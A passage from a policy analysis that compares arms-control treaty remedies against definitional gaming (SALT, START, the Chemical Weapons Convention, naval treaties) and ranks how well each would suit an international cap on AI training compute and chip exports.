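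For a compute cap, the dangerous information would include how a company trains its models, who its customers are, and what military work runs in the same building. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better technology may not solve this, because improving one part of verification can make another worse. He considers an agreement between Washington and Beijing to declare large training runs in advance, with operators keeping tamper-evident records of chip use. Better analysis of those records would reveal more violations, but also more secrets. If the operators then disclosed less, the remaining doubt would give opponents at home a reason to demand more assurance.

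Daley's historical example is the test-ban negotiation of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. His argument seems right as a warning, though it does not show that the process has no end. He also discusses hardware that confirms a rule has been kept without revealing the details. This would ease both problems if it worked and both governments trusted it.

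Daley's example also depends on a definition, because it covers runs above a set quantity of computation "performed by covered chips". A company could avoid having to declare a run by using chips just outside that category, and even perfect records from every covered chip would not reveal the run.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Most of the academic debate compares AI with nuclear weapons rather than with cruisers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear field. Critics have become more prominent since. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, the nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche objected that the analogy makes the nuclear record look better than it was and hides how AI differs. According to Minval Politika's Russian version of the essay, American pressure stopped the South Korean and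 Taiwanese bomb programmes, Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. On this reading, treaties and inspectors deserve less credit than the proposals for an "IAEA for AI" assume.

Panda and LaRoche also object that inspectors can account for nuclear material more easily than for the components of AI, that private companies build AI faster than governments can regulate it, and that AI has uses in almost every industry. The summary in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. In a 2026 podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear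 Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also rejects the comparison, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

These objections are strong against treating the nuclear order as a template but weaker against a compute cap, which targets chips because they are the part of AI most like nuclear material. Chips can't be copied the way models can, and very few factories can make the best ones. But a given stock of chips keeps becoming more useful, while 25 kg of uranium does not.

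Panda and McKeon count definitions among the points on which nuclear experience still offers useful guidance. They also criticize writers on AI for confusing two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks inside a country that civilian material stays civilian, while arms control treaties let one state check another's forces. A compute cap would need both, and definitions would serve a different purpose in each. An inspector inside a data centre needs to know which chips to count, while the rival government needs to know that both sides count the same way. Panda and McKeon add that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

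A War on the Rocks article on the September 2026 talks between the United States and China reaches a similar view for different reasons. It notes that the new dialogue and incident channel have no verification and do not amount to arms control, and it argues that neither country would be likely to accept limits while the military value of AI is so uncertain.

Much of what the naval and missile cases show about designers holds despite these criticisms, because chips now provide direct evidence of it. Nvidia's A800, H20 and RTX 6000D show that engineers will build to whatever a rule measures. In both fields, governments have also tended to draw the line around hardware they already have. A single number works less well for chips, because TPP captures less of a chip's value than tonnage did of a cruiser's. Electric power is the nearest equivalent to tonnage, since every part of a chip uses it,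 but chips differ widely in how much arithmetic they do per watt.

History is most useful for showing what happens between governments after a lawful design defeats a limit's purpose, which no chip rule has yet tested. The United States could respond to the H20 with a letter to Nvidia. Under a treaty, if a Chinese chip defeated the limit's purpose without breaking a rule, the United States could complain, but any remedy would need Beijing's consent. The State Department was in the same position with Moscow over the SS-19 missile in 1978.

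## Which treaty remedies against definitional gaming worked, and would they suit chips?

A state that has built a weapon that fits a gap in a treaty has little reason to help close the gap. Negotiators have therefore tried to write remedies into treaties beforehand. Some remedies change what the treaty measures, while others require the parties to show, declare or discuss what they build.

### Several measured attributes

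When a treaty measures one attribute, designers look for gains in the others, so negotiators often add a second. It then matters whether a weapon must exceed one limit or all of them before the rule applies. SALT II classed a missile as heavy if it exceeded a limit on either launch-weight or throw-weight, and no light missile seems to have grown past either limit. The American chip rule of October 2022 covered only chips that reached both of its thresholds, so Nvidia escaped it by slowing the links between chips. If the rule had covered chips that reached either threshold, it would have included the A800 and the H800 from the start, but it might also have included slow chips with fast links that nobody uses for AI. Like SALT II, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses an either-or test, covering any cluster that exceeds its limit on TPP or memory.

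START I also counted capacity that a missile did not use. Otherwise a party could have built a large new missile, tested it with one small warhead and added more in a crisis. The treaty set a minimum warhead count for such a missile, equal to 40 percent of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A new missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg and one 150 kg re-entry vehicle would have counted as carrying at least two warheads, because 400 divided by 150 is 2.7. Few missiles came under the formula, so there is little evidence of how well it worked.

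A chip treaty could apply the same idea to memory bandwidth. An H100 has about 4,720 TPP for every terabyte per second of bandwidth. The treaty could count each chip at its own TPP or at 40 percent of that ratio (about 1,890 TPP) for every terabyte per second of its bandwidth, whichever was higher.

| Chip | Own TPP | Memory bandwidth | Minimum from bandwidth | TPP counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
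| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 TB/s | 6,330 | 15,824 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 9,070 | 15,832 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,480 | 3.2 TB/s | 6,050 | 12,480 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 7,560 | 7,560 |

The H20 would count for more than three times its own TPP, and the other chips would count as before. But 40 percent has no special meaning for chips, so negotiators would have to bargain over the figure. If they set it above about 83 percent, the formula would also raise the count for Huawei's chip. Designers would also exploit features the formula still left out, such as the links between chips.

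### A total as well as a limit on each weapon

The Washington treaty let a navy build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as it could pay for. The 1930 London treaty ended that by capping total tonnage, but navies still built large cruisers. The caps also gave Japan a reason to understate its ships' tonnage and to design torpedo boats just small enough to be exempt.

SALT II made this kind of evasion harder. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981, and let each side choose its own mix. If a party had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever it held. The parties also agreed to count every silo in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a MIRV launcher, apparently because satellite images could not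 show which silos held MIRVed missiles.

Counting by type would suit chips that a maker has slowed through firmware. If any chip of a type had run at full speed, every chip of that type would count as a full-speed chip.

The United States came close to testing a limit on the total quantity of chips. Under a January 2025 rule, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* would have let each customer receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. *New BIS License Type C75* describes such quantities as well below what training the most advanced models requires. BIS abandoned the rule, so nobody learned whether buyers would have split their orders among several companies. A treaty limit on totals would need a reliable count of chips, which is much harder for outsiders to get than a count of missile silos.

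### A line at a named system

The SALT II negotiators used the SS-19 to define a heavy missile. This let them avoid arguing over a number that one side could not check, but it meant accepting the missile that had caused the dispute.

The benchmark was also fixed at the heaviest light missile deployed "as of the date of signature", so neither side could raise the limit by building something bigger. American chip policy has wavered on whether limits should stay fixed. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, contrasts the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" thresholds with a "sliding scale", under which Nvidia could sell better chips as Huawei's improved. Rhodium objects that a sliding scale rewards Beijing for supporting its own chip makers, since each advance would push Washington to relax the rules. The objection seems right, and it would be stronger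 in a treaty, where a party that built a better chip would raise the limit for itself.

Negotiators can also settle doubtful cases by name before signing. In January 1991 the United States told Soviet negotiators in writing that Pegasus, a satellite rocket launched from an aircraft, did not meet START's definition of a ballistic missile. The Soviet side accepted this, whereas in 1972 it had rejected the American statement on heavy missiles. A chip treaty could likewise list existing accelerators and the figure at which each one counts. That would decide in advance whether Nvidia's B200 processor, with its two large pieces of silicon, is one chip or two.

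### Tolerances

A tolerance works only if it is larger than the measurement error and the baseline stays fixed. SALT II's 5 percent rule failed the first condition in the SS-25 dispute, because the Americans could not measure old Soviet missiles that closely. If the baseline moved with each new version of a weapon, and each could be 5 percent better than the last, the fifteenth would be twice as good as the original.

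Measurement is a minor problem for chips on the market. The two published figures for the H100 differ by 0.05 percent, so a tolerance of 1 percent would prevent disputes over rounding. It would not stop designers from building to the limit, since they would aim for 1 percent above it. Tolerances are more useful for deciding whether a revised chip is still the model its owner declared.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

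The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to deal with questions about the SALT agreements. Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who met privately in Geneva. By September 1979 they had held fifteen sessions, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

Its charter covered compliance and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". This helped with definitional gaming because a government could question a design without first calling it a violation. The privacy rule also helped. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that the two sides could clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that the agreement was failing.

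The State Department's record of the cases, printed with the hearing, shows what the commission could do:

- In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw the radar of a Soviet air-defence system, the SA-5, apparently tracking long-range missiles in test flights. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air defences "in an ABM mode". The Soviets denied doing so and pointed out that the treaty let them use such radars for safety on test ranges. Soon after the Americans raised the matter, the activity stopped.
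- In 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula. This was lawful only if Kamchatka was already an ABM test range, and in 1972 the Soviets had neither confirmed nor denied an American list that left it out. The commission agreed that Kamchatka was a test range and clarified how a party could establish others.
- The Soviets complained about shelters of some 2,700 square feet that American crews put over Minuteman silos during construction work, because the shelters hid the silos from satellites. The United States said they only kept out the weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977, and gave them up in 1979.

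The commission did not settle the dispute over the SS-19. The Americans raised it in early 1975, and after some discussion the two sides left it to the SALT II negotiators. The commission also failed to resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union did not admit was a violation until 1989. The most likely reason for the difference is that a government gives up little by stopping a radar test or removing a shelter, but the SS-19 was a central part of Soviet forces.

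Both witnesses at the hearing had led the American side of the commission, and the administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, so they had reasons to praise the commission. Still, the record is more credible because it includes American concessions as well as Soviet ones. The commission also depended on governments wanting to use it. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes it as particularly active under Carter and heavily downplayed in Reagan's first term, when officials publicly accused the Soviets of cheating instead.

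A commission for chips would need engineers who could test a disputed design, and it would have to work much faster than the treaty commissions did. SALT's commission met two or three times a year, and New START's had to meet at least twice a year, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Nvidia offered the A800 about a month after the rule it was designed to fit. Unless a commission could review a chip before its maker had sold many, it would face the same problem that arose with the SS-19.

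### Exhibitions, inspections and flight-test data

The parties to SALT II lacked the shared data they needed to apply its rule on new types of missile, and START I supplied it. They exchanged their missiles' dimensions and weights, along with telemetry recordings from flight tests. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition under START. In a "technical characteristics" exhibition, a party displayed a missile so that inspectors could check the declared figures. In a "distinguishability" exhibition, it showed inspectors that they could tell one variant from another. A party had to exhibit a new variant between 15 and 30 days after giving notice.

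The declared throw-weights also came close to settling the old argument over the SS-25.

Russia complied with START's central limits throughout the treaty's 15 years, according to a 2010 US government report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. Disputes continued in the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. An American report in 2005 left issues open that included Russia's refusal to let inspectors measure missile canisters and its failure to provide some test data (Washington Times, 2010). By 2010 the parties had settled some of them, including the movement of road-mobile missiles and the inspection of re-entry vehicles, according to the Atlantic Council's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance*.

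Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, testified that the two sides had resolved most issues satisfactorily and that most had been about how to carry out the inspection rules (Arms Control Association, 2010). She was defending the new treaty, and the association, which carried her testimony in its newsletter, supported it too. But the disputes on the 2005 list are also mainly about access and information, which suggests START's definitions caused less trouble than SALT's had. The RS-24 is the main exception. The Moscow Times (2010) reports that the published account was a condensed version of a classified document, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the unresolved issues were.

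New START provided for fewer types of inspection than START. The Heritage Foundation, a critic of New START, counted only two of START's verification provisions that it kept relatively intact. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes telemetry as one of the main differences between the two treaties.

The equivalent for chips would be to hand over samples for the other side to put through agreed tests. Rivals can already buy most commercial chips, so exhibitions would be most useful for chips that a government keeps off the market. The choice of tests would matter as much as access. The H20 would have looked weak in a test of arithmetic alone, but also measuring how fast it generated long answers would have revealed the memory bandwidth that Nvidia had kept. As with missiles, the owner could limit the chip's performance during the test, so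 inspectors would also need the design data.

Neither kind of disclosure would reveal how many chips a country has. START inspectors could count missiles at declared bases and compare their counts with satellite photographs, but satellites cannot photograph chips inside a data centre.

### Definitions by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, reverses the logic of the Hague Declaration's "sole object" test. Under its general-purpose criterion, the convention covers every toxic chemical except those whose owners intend them for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which its inspectors use to decide what members must declare.

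In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The poison was a Novichok nerve agent, a group of chemicals that was not on the lists. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains that the lists had not changed since 1997. Using the poison was still illegal because the general-purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals.

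The members still wanted to update the lists. In January 2019 the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, agreed to add two families of agents. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it, according to Canada's envoy in Free Malaysia Today's *Chemical arms group agrees to ban Salisbury attack poison* (2019). Members had 90 days to object, and the question went to the annual conference. Russia complained that the families were broad enough to include substances of relatively low toxicity, and proposed several groups of its own. It dropped one after the organisation's director-general found that the group did not meet the criteria for listing.

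That November the conference adopted both sets of proposals by consensus, "after months of wrangling", according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) calls the change the first update to the list. It took effect in June 2020.

In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent that was still not on the lists. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia to clarify what had happened. Russia accused four European governments of misusing the convention and sent a long compilation of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address the questions. The members could have asked for a challenge inspection but did not. The criterion closed the gap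 in the definition but could not make a government cooperate. The dispute was about who had used the poison and whether Russia would answer, rather than whether an unlisted poison counted.

SALT II had a purpose test for bombers, tied to features a satellite could see. A future aircraft would count as a heavy bomber if it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was exempt only if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed it could not perform that mission. The Soviet Union promised to make such changes to 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force. The parties left the criteria for future bombers to the Standing Consultative Commission, and Graybeal told the senators that even the American agencies had found it hard to agree on them among themselves.

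SALT II also caused trouble by restricting "rapid reload" of silos without defining the term. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*, the United States informally took it to mean reloading in under 24 hours. A congressional panel had warned in 1978 that the Soviets could already reload the silos of their cold-launched missiles, which testimony suggested would take only hours. The magazine was suspicious of Soviet intentions, but the treaty plainly set no time limit.

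A purpose test would be much harder to apply to chips than to poisons. Nerve agents have almost no civilian use, so any sizeable stock is suspect, but the same accelerator can run a search engine or train a banned model. The chemical definition's reference to quantities is more useful. Scher and colleagues' threshold would be reached by 48 gaming cards, which is a normal number for a café with 48 seats but would need another explanation in a building without customers. A treaty could therefore exempt civilian owners whose equipment matched their business, though this would lead to arguments about which businesses need what.

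Observable differences would also help. Gaming cards generally lack the stacked memory and fast links of data-centre accelerators, and an inspector can check for both by looking at the card. An exemption based on those features would be harder to abuse than the American test of whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres.

### A notification zone below the limit

The United States tried another approach in 2023, when BIS revised its chip thresholds and created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter could sell some less powerful data-centre chips to China without a licence if it notified BIS first. Export Compliance Daily's *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC* (2024) describes the exception as covering chips just below the control parameters. According to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing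 Authorized (ACA)*, it excludes the most powerful chips if they are designed or marketed for data centres, but allows fast chips made for other uses, such as gaming.

The exporter has to file the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet, and BIS has 25 days to say whether the sale needs a licence. BIS limits each notice to six items and one end user, according to its *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*. The lawyers McClafferty and Mince (2024) warned clients in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* not to expect routine approval. BIS later dropped the notice requirement for sales to some other destinations, according to *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*.

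Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the notification zone. The H20, L20 and L2 sit just under its lower edge for data-centre chips, so Nvidia could sell all three without notice. The ordinary RTX 4090 was eligible for notification, but Nvidia brought out the 4090D, which needed none. A company will usually give up a little performance to avoid asking, because a sale that needs no notice carries no risk of refusal.

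The zone therefore mostly lowered the effective limit. That weakened the chips China could buy, but it gave BIS no early look at the H20. The naval treaty of 1936 avoided this problem by requiring notice of each new warship in the main categories four months before construction, whether or not the ship was near a limit. A chip treaty could require notice of every new accelerator design above a threshold so low that designing a chip to stay under it would not be worthwhile. But a treaty partner cannot refuse a licence, so the treaty would also need a way to respond to the notice, such as a standing commission that could discuss the design before production.

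### Escalator and revision clauses

The 1936 escalator clause let navies respond to Japan, but only by raising their own limits. The default also weakened restraint, because the limit on battleship guns rose automatically for everyone when Japan refused the lower cap.

The ABM Treaty provided for a joint review every five years, which gave the parties a regular occasion to agree but no more reason to do so. They carried out the first review in 1977 within the Standing Consultative Commission and recorded their conclusions in a joint communiqué. By the third, in 1988, relations had worsened over compliance. The American delegation's instructions, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, were to seek the dismantling of the Krasnoyarsk radar and another at Gomel, but to "refrain from entering into negotiations" on the outstanding issues.

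The Novichok listing is the best example of a revision that worked, but it took 27 months from the attack in Salisbury to the new list. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as estimated in Scher and colleagues' draft, a compute cap would loosen about twelvefold in that time. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year, or almost 9 percent a month. They could hardly negotiate each step, but they could write the reductions into the treaty and require a joint decision to stop them, which would reverse the default of 1936. Because the estimate is uncertain, both sides would want a way to correct it.

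Frequent changes also have a drawback, as the H20 shows. Rhodium reports that the American government restricted the chip by letter in April 2025 without a final rule, and that officials later described the ban as leverage in negotiations. It expects Chinese developers to keep supporting domestic suppliers as a hedge against another crackdown. A schedule fixed in advance would be less unsettling than revisions at one government's discretion, because companies could plan their designs and factories around it.

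### Ranking the remedies

The ranking below is based on how well each remedy limited gaming or settled disputes about it, and on the number and quality of the cases.

| Rank | Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Fit with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exhibitions, inspections and shared data | Fairly strong, mostly from START | Good for designs, poor for numbers |
| 2 | A limit on the total | Moderate, from London and START | Good if inspectors can count chips |
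| 3 | Several attributes joined by "or" | Moderate, from missiles and chips | Good, but designers will seek the next gap |
| 4 | A line at a named system | Moderate, from one line that lasted 30 years | Useful as a starting point only |
| 5 | A standing commission | Moderate for small disputes, weak for large ones | Good if it can act within weeks |
| 6 | Definition by purpose | Strong on closing gaps, weak on enforcement | Useful for exemptions |
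| 7 | Escalator and revision clauses | Weak and mixed | Essential |
| 8 | Tolerances | Weak, from one failure | Minor |
| 9 | A notification zone | Very weak, from one rule that Nvidia designed around | Promising without a lower edge |

START combined the top two remedies with each other and with named systems, definitions based on several attributes, and a standing commission, so nobody can say which of them contributed most. The superpowers also signed START as the Cold War was ending, when they had less reason to exploit it. The same remedies might have worked less well between them in 1975, or between the United States and China today.

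The evidence is better for joining attributes with "or", so that meeting any one of them is enough, because it also comes from hostile settings. The Soviet Union kept to the heavy-missile threshold even when its relations with the United States were at their worst in the 1980s. The 2023 chip rule ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China by making high total processing performance (TPP) enough by itself to trigger the controls. Nvidia then gave the H20 high memory bandwidth, which the rule did not measure, but the H20 was much weaker for training than the chips it replaced.

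Purpose definitions rank sixth here because the chemical case depends on a poison having few legitimate uses, and the version for bombers never took effect. They could rank higher on the chemical evidence alone, and a lawyer might reasonably put them first.

The ranking is least helpful for judging revision, because a compute cap that used the five best remedies but kept a fixed limit would still allow more capable models every year, even if every party complied and inspectors counted accurately.
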